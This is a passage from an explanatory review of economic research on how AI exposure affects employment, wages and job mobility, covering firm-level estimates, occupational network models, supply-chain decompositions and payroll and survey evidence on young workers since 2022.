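where $w_{u,f}$ is the share of the firm's workers in 2005–2009 who had graduated from university $u$, and $g_{u,t}$ is the share of that university's graduates at other firms who now develop AI. A firm with 60% of its workers from a university where the share is 2%, and 40% from one where it is 0.5%, has a predicted share of 1.4%. Firms also choose which tasks to automate, so Hampole and colleagues predict each occupation's exposure from the AI applications of all other firms.

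The table gives the percentage change in an occupation's employment at a firm over five years. The ranges cover versions with different controls.

| One standard deviation more | Without the instruments | With the instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | −5.7 to −8.7 | −10.4 to −15.6 |
| Concentration, at the same mean exposure | +1.3 to +1.9 | +7.5 to +9.1 |
| AI use by the firm | +10.3 to +11.2 | +19.7 to +19.8 |

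All three signs agree with the model. The result for concentration could have contradicted it, because $\eta_o$ is squared and the model can't produce a negative effect. The size of this effect is less certain, since the instruments make it at least four times as large in most versions. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement error, which is plausible because concentration is hard to measure at a firm with only a few AI applications. The results are also more credible because the February 2025 version used a different instrument, based on which other firms an employer hires from, and found similar effects of about −14% and +8%.

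Firms tied to leading universities might have grown faster for other reasons. To check this, Hampole and colleagues removed the 50 universities and 50 firms with the most AI workers, along with the technology industries. They describe the resulting estimates as mildly weaker. This is accurate for the effect of mean exposure, which changed little, but the effect of the firm's AI use fell from about 20% to 11% in one version and 8% in another. In a separate analysis of firms' total employment, the effect was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 before the exclusions. The growth of AI-using firms therefore seems real, but its effect on each occupation is uncertain.

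### Why the net effect is modest

Hampole and colleagues combined the estimates to calculate how AI changed employment in each occupational group over five years, relative to average employment growth. The table shows some of the results in per cent. A positive number in the mean exposure column means that the group's tasks were less exposed than average.

| Group | Mean exposure | Concentration | Employers' AI use | Total |
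|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Management | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Office and administrative | +3.1 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

For business and financial staff, shifting time to other tasks offset more than half of the loss from substitution. Food workers' tasks were hardly exposed, but their employers rarely used AI and so grew more slowly. The net effect was close to zero for the middle 60% of jobs by pay and about +3% for the best-paid, even though well-paid jobs were the most exposed. AI exposure accounts for 14% to 16% of the variation in occupations' employment growth.

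These results concern how AI redistributed jobs, not how many jobs it created or destroyed. The calculation measures every group against the average, so the gains and losses must add up to zero. If AI had reduced employment by 5% in every occupation, the table would look the same.

These estimates also concern an older kind of AI. The data end in 2023 and the estimates track employment for five years, so they cover only applications that firms had adopted by about 2018. The sample includes only publicly traded companies and leaves out computing occupations, because many workers in those occupations build or maintain the AI. Hampole and colleagues expect generative AI to work through the same mechanisms but affect different tasks.

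*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied the same exposure measure to US tax records for firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. After adoption, wages grew 2% to 3% more for the most exposed tenth of workers than for their colleagues, and the exposed workers were no more likely to have the sharp drop in earnings that suggests a layoff. At firms that were cutting staff, however, exposed workers lost roughly 6% to 7%.

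### How much more customers buy

Whether a firm grows after automating depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of a service by 20%, and the firm cuts its price by 10%. The table shows how employment changes at different elasticities.

| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
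|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5.4% | −15.7% |
| 1 | +11.1% | −11.1% |
| 2 | +23.5% | −1.2% |
| 3 | +37.2% | +9.7% |

Employment grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.1. If the firm passed on more of its savings, a lower elasticity would be enough.

Hampole and colleagues' model includes demand at two levels. Managers use more of an occupation's output when it becomes cheaper. If this response ($\chi$) were stronger than the ease of replacing labour with software ($\nu$), $\eta_m$ would be positive and exposure would raise employment even if it were evenly spread. When a firm's prices fall, customers also switch to it from competitors. In the model, a more productive firm hires more people in an occupation if customers switch between firms more readily than managers switch between occupations.

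When a firm grows by taking customers from its competitors, total employment may not rise. An insurer that handles claims more cheaply can cut its premiums and attract its rivals' customers, but if every insurer does the same, the total number of claims is unlikely to grow much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds that workers who lose their jobs spend less, and that each firm ignores the part of this lost spending that falls on other firms. Its model therefore predicts more automation than would be best for firms collectively. Estimates that compare firms within the same year can't detect a loss of spending that affects them all.

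### When one task cannot be automated

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10%. Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the remaining work could grow to fill the day, or there could be less work and fewer workers. Demand affects which of these happens, and so does the way the tasks depend on one another.

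Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe is not much use. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs of this kind in *O-Ring Automation* by multiplying the quality of the tasks together, so one bad task spoils the whole product. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one task leaves more time for the others.

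In a simplified job with three tasks, the quality of each task equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. A machine can do any of the tasks with a quality of ⅓, the same as the worker achieves by dividing the day equally among them.

| Tasks automated | Quality of the three tasks | Value of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ | 1/27 |
| One | ⅓ × ½ × ½ | 1/12 |
| Two | ⅓ × ⅓ × 1 | 1/9 |
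| All three | ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ | 1/27 |

Suppose automating two of a job's three tasks triples the value of the output, but automating the third would undo the gain. An exposure index would score this job at two-thirds or higher, even though automating the first two tasks makes the worker more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that these indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. But the occupation may still shrink. If each worker produces three times as much and customers want only twice as much, the firm needs a third fewer workers.

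*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models when a job disappears altogether. A person keeps the job as long as there is at least one core task AI can't do. If AI can do a share $p$ of all tasks and a job has $n$ core tasks, drawn independently, the probability that AI can do the whole job is $p^n$. With 20 core tasks, this is 12% when $p$ is 0.9 but 82% when $p$ is 0.99, so many jobs could become fully automatable within a short period. Independence is a strong assumption, because an AI system that can do one of a claims clerk's tasks can probably do similar ones. This makes full automation more likely than the formula implies when $p$ is 0.9.

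The order of the tasks can matter too, even when the share exposed to AI is the same. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which passing work between a person and a machine takes time. Suppose AI can do three of six steps, saving 15 minutes on each, and each hand-over takes 10 minutes. If the three steps come first, there is one hand-over and the firm saves 35 minutes, but if they alternate with human steps, there are five hand-overs and the firm loses 5 minutes.

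Such links can delay automation for a long time. Feigenbaum and Gross studied why the American telephone company AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators with automatic switching. Connecting calls was a narrow task, but nearly everything else in the business depended on how the operators did it, so AT&T had to reorganise around the new machines.

The effect on pay and employment also depends on whether AI takes over the expert part of a job. Gans describes a theory by Autor and Thompson in which software that does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping leaves mostly difficult cases. Fewer people can then do the job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software does the difficult part instead, more people qualify, so employment may rise while pay falls. Lund and colleagues report a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey that used job advertisements in 39 countries. It found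 that after automation lowered the expertise a job required, wages stagnated, as the theory predicts, but employment fell, which the theory does not predict.

### What a single average leaves out

Researchers could recover some of the missing information without rating any new tasks, by publishing each occupation's concentration as well as its mean. In the Eloundou ratings, an occupation whose tasks all get half credit has the same mean, 0.5, as one that gets full credit for half of its tasks and none for the rest, but the first has a concentration of 0 and the second 0.25. Readers would need to interpret the concentration carefully, because half credit in those ratings doesn't mean that AI can do half of the task.

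Task ratings don't record which task delays the others, the order in which people do them, or anything about customers or employers. Food preparation and serving had almost no exposed tasks, but Hampole and colleagues estimate that AI reduced its share of employment more than that of business and financial staff, because growing firms employed few cooks.

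## How a shock spreads to related occupations and industries

A shock to other people's jobs can reach workers whose own tasks are not exposed to AI. For example, AI can reduce the demand for cooks without automating any of their tasks, because their employers grow more slowly than others. Shocks spread by three routes. First, displaced workers apply for jobs that use similar skills, which makes those jobs harder to get and may hold down their pay. Second, an industry that adopts a technology may buy more or less from its suppliers. Third, customers buy more when prices fall and less when their own incomes fall.

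### Similar tasks and job moves

If displaced workers look for similar work, the similarity of two occupations' descriptions should predict how many people move between them. Seegmiller and colleagues tested this with data from Burning Glass Technologies, a labour-market data company. They estimated

$$\log(\text{share}_{i \to j}) = \alpha + \beta\,\rho_{ij} + \alpha_i + \alpha_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

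where the share is the fraction of people leaving occupation $i$ who go to occupation $j$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two task descriptions. In the fullest version, the terms $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ allow for differences between occupations that have nothing to do with the match, such as retail jobs attracting people from everywhere.

Similarity clearly predicts moves, and does so better than a count of shared words. Its t-statistics range from about 15 to 23, where anything above 2 is conventionally significant. Similarity explains between 14% and 21% of the remaining variation (the within R-squared).

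That leaves 79% to 86% unexplained. Part of this is probably chance, and the rest may reflect pay, licences, location and which employers are hiring. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that nursing assistants become nurses much more often than nurses become nursing assistants. The test also leaves out pairs of occupations with no recorded moves, because zero has no logarithm. It therefore shows that similarity helps to predict how common a move is, but not whether it helps to predict which moves never happen.

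Vectors built from career histories, such as Clement's, use people's actual moves between jobs, but they still don't give the number of people who move or the number of jobs open to them, and a model of unemployment needs both.

### A model of unemployment on a mobility network

del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, built such a model. It uses a mobility network, a map of occupations whose links show how often workers move between them. The network covers 464 US occupations and comes from job changes between 2010 and 2017. The weight of the link from occupation $i$ to occupation $j$ is

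$$A_{ii} = r, \qquad A_{ij} = (1-r)\,P_{ij} \quad (i \neq j)$$

where $r$ is the probability that someone who changes jobs stays in the same occupation, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of those leaving occupation $i$ who go to $j$. Unlike text similarity, these weights can differ by direction.

The simulation repeats four steps:

1. **Separations.** Employers dismiss a small share of workers at random. They dismiss more in any occupation where the number of jobs, counting both filled posts and vacancies, is above a target. Automation lowers the target.
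2. **Vacancies.** Employers open some vacancies at random, and more in occupations that are below their target.
3. **Applications.** Each unemployed person sends one application. The probability that a person from occupation $i$ applies to occupation $j$ is $v_j A_{ij} / \sum_l v_l A_{il}$, where $v_j$ is the number of vacancies in $j$.
4. **Hiring.** Each vacancy that has applicants takes one of them at random. The others stay open until the next round, along with the new vacancies from step 2.

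In the first step, each worker's extra probability of dismissal is $\gamma$ times the number of surplus jobs, divided by the number of people employed, where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. If an occupation has 1,000 workers, 50 vacancies and a target of 950 jobs, its 1,050 jobs exceed the target by 100. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, each worker's risk of dismissal rises by 0.1 × 100 / 1,000, or one percentage point.

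In the third step, people are more likely to apply to occupations that have strong links to their own and many vacancies. For example, a clerk's link to sales work might have a weight of 0.6, with 10 vacancies in sales, while the link to warehouse work has a weight of 0.3, with 40 vacancies in warehouses. The clerk is then twice as likely to apply for warehouse work (0.3 × 40 = 12) as for sales work (0.6 × 10 = 6).

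In the fourth step, some applicants don't get jobs even when there are enough vacancies. When $s$ people each apply at random for one of $v$ vacancies, employers fill about $v(1 - e^{-s/v})$ of them. If 100 people apply for 100 vacancies, only about 63 are filled, because some vacancies attract several applicants and others attract none.

### The same 100 workers with different neighbours

This formula shows why related occupations matter. Suppose software displaces 100 claims clerks, who can realistically apply only to two related office occupations. In the first case, the software doesn't affect those occupations, which have 100 vacancies between them and no other applicants. In the second case, it affects them too, so they have only 50 vacancies and 100 displaced workers of their own. Another 50 vacancies open in occupations that none of these workers can enter. In the third case, all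 the displaced workers can also apply for those other 50 vacancies, and everything else is the same as in the second. Each case covers one round of applications.

| Case | Vacancies within reach | Applicants | Vacancies filled | Claims clerks hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours unexposed | 100 | 100 | 63 | 63 |
| Neighbours exposed | 50 | 200 | 49 | 25 |
| Neighbours exposed, all jobs open to everyone | 100 | 200 | 86 | 43 |

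The claims clerks' own exposure is the same in both cases, but 37 of them are still unemployed after one round in the first case and 75 in the second. If they could also apply for the distant jobs, 18 more of them would find work.

### What the network adds to unemployment

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the full model with Frey and Osborne's estimates of how likely each occupation was to be automatable. For simplicity, they treated a probability of 0.72 as if automation would remove 72% of the occupation's jobs, which is not what the estimates mean. They spread the change over 30 years, with most of it in about ten, and assumed that less automatable occupations gained as many jobs as the others lost. They then compared the real network with one in which anyone can move to any occupation equally easily.

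| | Real network | Any worker can take any job |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before the shock | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Peak unemployment | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before the shock | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Peak long-term unemployment | 2.6% | Nearly unchanged |

Before any automation, barriers between occupations make unemployment about 29% higher than it would be without them. An earlier version of the paper, *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), gave a figure of roughly 25%. The automation shock then adds 1.4 percentage points to unemployment on the real network, compared with 0.6 points without barriers. Both effects occur even though the total number of jobs that employers want never falls.

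Occupations with the same exposure can have opposite outcomes. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation probability of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by about 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers and electricians have probabilities below 0.2, yet their long-term unemployment rises because people displaced from other jobs compete with them. A retraining programme targeted by exposure score alone would include pharmacy aides and leave out electricians.

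How exposure is distributed among occupations matters more than its average level. When the researchers randomly shuffled the automation probabilities among occupations, the results supported their view that the damage comes from exposed occupations being close together. When they used alternative scores, which rated most occupations as similarly suitable for machine learning, overall unemployment hardly changed. Low-paid workers were more likely to be in badly placed occupations under the Frey and Osborne scenario, but not under the alternative scores.

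These results are scenarios, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The model assumes that people can move anywhere in the country, that wages don't respond and that the links between occupations stay fixed. The researchers set several parameters to reproduce the relationship between vacancies and unemployment in the US from 2007 to 2018. That fit supports the model's description of the economy as a whole, but it doesn't test the predictions for individual occupations such as dispatchers or electricians. A different calibration changed the numbers but left the overall assessment much the same.

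The network also suggests where retraining might help. In one experiment, the researchers linked pairs of occupations that share work activities, one with rising long-term unemployment and one with falling, and this reduced the harm. Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, used a network of shared skills and also found that its structure worsened the effects of automation for some sectors and softened them for others. Recommendations that accounted for shared skills were better than those based only on automation risk and job growth.

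### Why exposed occupations cluster

Occupations that use similar skills tend to be exposed together because they contain similar tasks, and a technology that can do a task in one of them can often do it in the others. For example, a data analyst worried about AI could most easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but AI can do much of that work too.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) measured this clustering for 306 US occupations. Fan used about 200 O\*NET ratings to score each occupation on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, then used ChatGPT to assess whether generative AI, or older machines and software, could do each of 19,200 tasks without human involvement. Exposure to older automation was clustered in manual work and exposure to AI in cognitive work. For example, economists scored 0.86 for AI exposure and electrical engineers 0.71,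 compared with 0.08 for licensed practical nurses and 0.02 for textile machine operators. Some clustering is almost inevitable because the skill ratings and the tasks both come from O\*NET.

Technology may also spread between similar occupations. Feng and Rutherford (2022), in *The Dynamic Resilience of Urban Labour Networks*, give the example of autonomous driving, which might pass from lorries to tractors and then to mining vehicles. Their simulation assumes this process rather than testing it, by setting the probability that technology spreads between two occupations equal to their skill similarity. They also measured how far the occupations best placed to spread technology were the exposed ones. This overlap was weaker in larger cities when they used Frey and Osborne's exposure estimates, but stronger when they used Webb's AI measure. Weaknesses in exposure scores carry over into any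 model of how a shock spreads that starts from them.

### Outside options and wages

Clustering affects pay as well as unemployment. When demand for an occupation falls, some workers leave if they have good outside options (other jobs they could take), which limits the fall in pay for those who stay. If those options have worsened too, fewer people leave and pay falls further.

Fan illustrates this with two cognitive and two manual occupations. The share of a demand shock that ends up in relative wages, called the pass-through, is

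$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \lambda}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how strongly employers' demand for an occupation responds to its wage, and $\lambda$ measures how readily workers leave the affected jobs for unaffected ones. If demand falls for both cognitive occupations, their workers have to switch to manual work, and $\lambda$ equals $\theta$, the ease of moving between kinds of skill. If it falls for only one, they can move to the other, and $\lambda$ equals $\theta/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ measures how well the skill transfers between occupations that use it.

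Fan estimated $\theta$ at 1.10 and $\rho$ at 0.77 for cognitive skills, and took a value of 1.34 for $\sigma$ from earlier research. Putting these numbers into the example gives:

| Where demand falls | $\lambda$ | Pass-through | Fall in relative pay if it would be 10% with nobody able to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cognitive occupation | 4.8 | 22% | 2.2% |
| Both cognitive occupations | 1.1 | 55% | 5.5% |

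The second shock costs each worker two and a half times as much, although it is no larger for any one occupation.

Real occupations combine all three skills, so the differences among them are smaller. Fan's estimates of pass-through range from 20% to 50% and average about 35% for older automation and 37% for AI. A standard model, in which workers move equally easily between any two occupations, gives 30% for every occupation. Among workers whose relative wages fall by about a third, moving to another occupation recovers 20% of the loss from older automation and 27% of the loss from AI.

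Recovery is better for AI because cognitive skills seem to transfer more easily than manual ones, for which $\rho$ is 0.48. However, the standard errors of the two estimates are 0.13 and 0.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The 27% is less certain than the other figures, both for this reason and because nobody has observed the wage effects behind it. Fan assumes that AI exposure will reduce wages by as much as the same amount of automation exposure did between 1980 and 2010. The estimate of how readily workers change occupation also comes from that period.

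For AI, pass-through is around 35% in the most exposed occupations and highest, at 40% to 45%, in the least exposed ones, whose relative pay rises. Displaced office workers can't easily become nurses or electricians, so they don't compete those gains away. In the mobility-network model, displaced workers do compete with electricians, because its scenario automates much of the manual work from which people can become electricians.

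The speed of change also matters. In a scenario where AI has as large an effect by 2030 as automation has had since 1985, workers' moves absorb less than a third of the change in demand at first, and about another third over the following decades. Moving offsets roughly a third of workers' wage losses during the transition. This share is not comparable with the 27% above, and is higher partly because people in this version of the model can discover new talents each year.

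Fan's model has no unemployment and the mobility-network model has no wage changes, so the first puts the whole adjustment into wages and the second puts it into unemployment. In practice, some displaced workers would accept lower pay and others would wait for a better job. Adding the two models' results together would count some of the harm twice. In both models, the result depends on the exposure of neighbouring occupations, and this shared finding is more informative than either model's numerical estimates.

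### Supply chains and demand

When an industry changes how it works, the effect on its suppliers depends on what it buys. Economists trace this effect with input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains* (Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) combines the OECD's tables for trade between countries with TechXposure, the patent-based database of Prytkova and colleagues. A value chain is the series of industries, often in several countries, that contribute to a finished product.

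They split the change in each industry's employment between 2012 and 2019 into three parts. In simplified form, the number of jobs that a product supports in a supplying industry is

$$\text{jobs} = e \times s \times F$$

where $F$ is final sales of the product, $s$ is the supplier's share of the product's value, and $e$ is the number of workers the supplier needs for each unit of value it adds. Changes in $F$ are the demand part, changes in $s$ the supply-chain part, and changes in $e$ the productivity part.

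Take a seat manufacturer that supplies a car industry, with invented figures:

| | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car sales | $100 million | $110 million |
| Seat manufacturer's share of the value | 10% | 12% |
| Workers per $1 million of value added | 20 | 16 |
| Jobs at the seat manufacturer | 200 | 211.2 |

The method changes one item at a time and averages each item's effect over different orders of the changes. Higher car sales add 19.6 jobs, the seat manufacturer's larger share adds 38, and higher productivity removes 46.4. The total is a gain of 11.2 jobs, which alone would make the changes look much smaller than they were.

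Bontadini and colleagues found similar offsetting. For each country and industry, they multiplied the industry's TechXposure score by the country's earlier investment in computer and electronic equipment per worker, a proxy for its capacity to adopt the technology. They then compared the result with employment growth for each of nine families of technology. Across manufacturing and services together, exposure had almost no detectable relationship with total employment, but it was related to some components of employment growth. For instance, exposure to 3D printing was associated with fewer workers per unit of value and with higher final demand.

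In manufacturing, greater exposure to computer vision was associated with job losses through productivity, but a larger role in supply chains offset about two-thirds of them. In services, greater exposure was associated with more jobs serving foreign customers, mostly through a larger role in supply chains. These results suggest that digital technology saves labour in manufacturing and widens the market for services.

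This evidence is suggestive at best. There are 216 estimates (nine technologies, four outcomes, two definitions of employment and three groups of industries), and about 11 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance if exposure had no effect. Bontadini and colleagues describe the results as correlations, not causal effects.

The study also relates an industry's employment to its own exposure, not to that of its customers or suppliers. It can show that exposed industries came to supply more or less to others, but not whether automation at a car plant reduced employment at the seat manufacturer. The same tables could be used to test that, but each supplier would need a score for its customers' exposure, weighted by how much each customer buys.

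Demand can spread gains as well as losses, as it probably did in the inventive industries that Kogan and colleagues studied. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) combines demand and worker moves in one model. In that model, the spread of wage changes depends on how readily people change occupation.

### Which routes an embedding can represent

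The three routes need different data, and text helps with only some of it.

| Route | What an embedding can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Worker moves | Occupations with similar tasks, including new ones with no record of moves | How many people move and in which direction, vacancies, competing applicants |
| Supply chains | Industries with related products or methods | Who buys from whom, and how much |
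| Demand | Very little | How sales respond to prices, and how households spend their income |

Text similarity is most useful for worker moves, where it has passed a test against real behaviour. It can be misleading for supply chains, because two rival car manufacturers have nearly identical descriptions but may sell each other nothing. It can also miss links through demand. A café near an insurer's head office may rely on the claims department for its lunch trade, though neither business's description would mention the other. Estimating an economic shock's ripple effects, as Kim and colleagues claim Labor Space can do, would therefore require flow data for at least two of the three routes.

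Text data can also help fill gaps in flow data. A network of 464 occupations has nearly 215,000 possible moves from one occupation to another, and even a large survey will record few or no people making many of them. Some of those moves are impossible, but others are just rare or new. Researchers could use task similarity to estimate the missing links, then check the estimates against moves in later years.

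## Employment and hiring in exposed occupations since 2022

Researchers use records of employment, hiring and pay to find out whether AI has already caused a labour shock. Most rank occupations by an exposure score and make a difference-in-differences comparison around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The usual test and what it assumes

In the simplest version of this comparison, researchers estimate

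$$\log Y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \gamma_t + \beta\,(E_o \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

where $Y_{ot}$ is employment in occupation $o$ in month $t$, $E_o$ is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before. The term $\alpha_o$ removes permanent differences between occupations, such as their size, and $\gamma_t$ removes anything that affects all occupations equally in a given month. What remains is $\beta$, the extra change in exposed occupations.

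Suppose employment of young workers goes from 100 to 89 in exposed occupations and from 100 to 110 in the others. The difference in growth is −21 percentage points. In logarithms, $\beta$ is log(0.89) − log(1.10), or −0.21. Exposed employment is therefore 19% below the 110 it would have reached if it had grown as fast as employment in the others.

The shortfall is an effect of AI only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether employment in the two groups followed similar trends before 2022. Even if it did, another shock could have hit the exposed occupations around the time of ChatGPT's release.

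The comparison also assumes that AI does not affect employment in the less exposed group. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and 10 move from exposed to less exposed jobs. Employment is then 90 in one group and 110 in the other, so the estimated shortfall is 18%, although nobody is out of work. The comparison can also understate losses, because $\gamma_t$ would absorb any loss that AI caused equally in all occupations.

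A final difficulty is choosing the date from which to measure AI's effects. ChatGPT made the public aware of language models, but the models had been improving before its release and kept improving afterwards. Employers may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do later, so AI could affect hiring before anyone at the firm uses it.

### Young workers in American payroll records

The numbers in the example come from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou score. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in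 the other three. The shortfall in the more exposed occupations relative to the others has widened since July 2025, when it was 15% by the same calculation.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Because workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, their losses have little effect on total employment. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the sample as a whole.

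The difference between age groups is evidence against some rival explanations. If customers had wanted fewer accounts or less software, firms should have needed fewer experienced accountants and programmers as well. But when a firm stops hiring without dismissing anyone, its youngest age group shrinks first, whatever the reason for the freeze. Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages, which hurts people looking for a first job. Exposed occupations could suffer more from such a slowdown because many of their workers start after college, at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the numbers for that age group are small and volatile.

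They also compared the most and least exposed fifths directly, controlling for other features of occupations. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate needs to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Controls | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
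|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Working from home | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Of the controls, only education changes the estimate much, reducing it by at least half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see two possible reasons. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. Or something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case the estimate without the control is too large. These explanations are hard to tell apart because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare. But among occupations with less than 30% graduates,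 the most exposed still shrank while the least exposed grew, which is some evidence of an effect beyond education. That gap extended to workers as old as 30.

The main estimate in earlier versions of the study controlled for shocks to individual firms, which addressed more rival explanations at once than any other control. The researchers compared exposure groups within the same firm in the same month, so that a bad year at one company could not produce the gap. They found a relative decline of 13% in data to July 2025 and 16% in data to September 2025. The main estimate in the August 2026 version is the 19% decline from the simpler comparison. The estimates with firm controls still point to a decline, but they have become less convincing because their precision varies with the sample and they changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved how they matched job titles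 to occupations.

Records of Claude use provide some evidence about the mechanism. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included three measures in one model: overall use of Claude for an occupation's tasks, automated use and augmentative use. For each standard deviation increase in automated use, employment growth was 9.8 points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and 3.6 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with a difference close to zero for those over 40. More augmentative use was associated with 2.4 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern, although Claude's users are not typical of the workforce.

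Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, and starting salaries for young recruits were not clearly related to exposure. The payroll measure leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which are a larger part of pay in many exposed jobs, so it could miss some of the adjustment in pay.

### Payroll records and national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results from ADP payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The size of the gap in the payroll data may be particular to ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms and employ an unusually high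 share of people in exposed occupations.

The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did 7.4 points worse than unexposed ones in the payroll data but 24.5 points better in the survey. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey to account for migration. Using unweighted counts of respondents raises the survey's overall gap to 4.7 points, still well below the payroll figure.

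The evidence for a gap in white-collar industries is therefore good, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to all young Americans in exposed jobs. Young people ADP's clients didn't hire may also have found similar work at small or new firms outside the sample. Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, found patterns by age and industry in government records similar to the payroll results, but those records don't include occupations.

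Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study. They think AI may be playing a meaningful role but say they cannot yet determine this definitively.

### Trouble before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, report that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas a decline caused by ChatGPT and its successors should have begun after it. They divided the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in each occupational group and state by the number employed there, for each month from January 2015 to October 2025.

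People in exposed occupations are usually much less likely to claim unemployment benefits than people in unexposed ones, such as construction workers. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters from 2023 to 2025 it disappeared. In the most exposed occupations, the risk of claiming rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, became generally available in June 2022, but its release can't explain similar increases in office administration, law and engineering.

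This result conflicts less with the payroll study than the two titles suggest. Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so if firms cut back by hiring fewer beginners, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues find, claims would not show most of the decline in employment. The claims data also divide the economy into only 22 occupational groups and don't separate young workers from old.

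Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they calculated

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{p(g \mid t, \text{exposed}) - p(g \mid t)}{p(g \mid t)}$$

where $p(g \mid t)$ is class $g$'s share of all jobs started in month $t$ after graduation, and $p(g \mid t, \text{exposed})$ is its share of jobs started in the most exposed tenth of occupations. If a class accounts for 10% of all new jobs but 9% of the exposed ones, its gap is −10%.

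The classes of 2013 to 2020 had nearly identical gaps at each stage after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse both before and after ChatGPT's release, with no sharp change when it came out. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally. This suggests that the market for graduates weakened overall, not only in the occupations where AI is most useful.

Another of their results, which could be read as an effect of AI, depends on how long they observed each class. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, whereas earlier graduates in such jobs had searched for less time. The data on job starts end in December 2024, so the researchers could follow recent classes only briefly. When they counted only jobs started within 12 months of May of the graduation year, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had found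 work faster than their classmates, as earlier graduates had.

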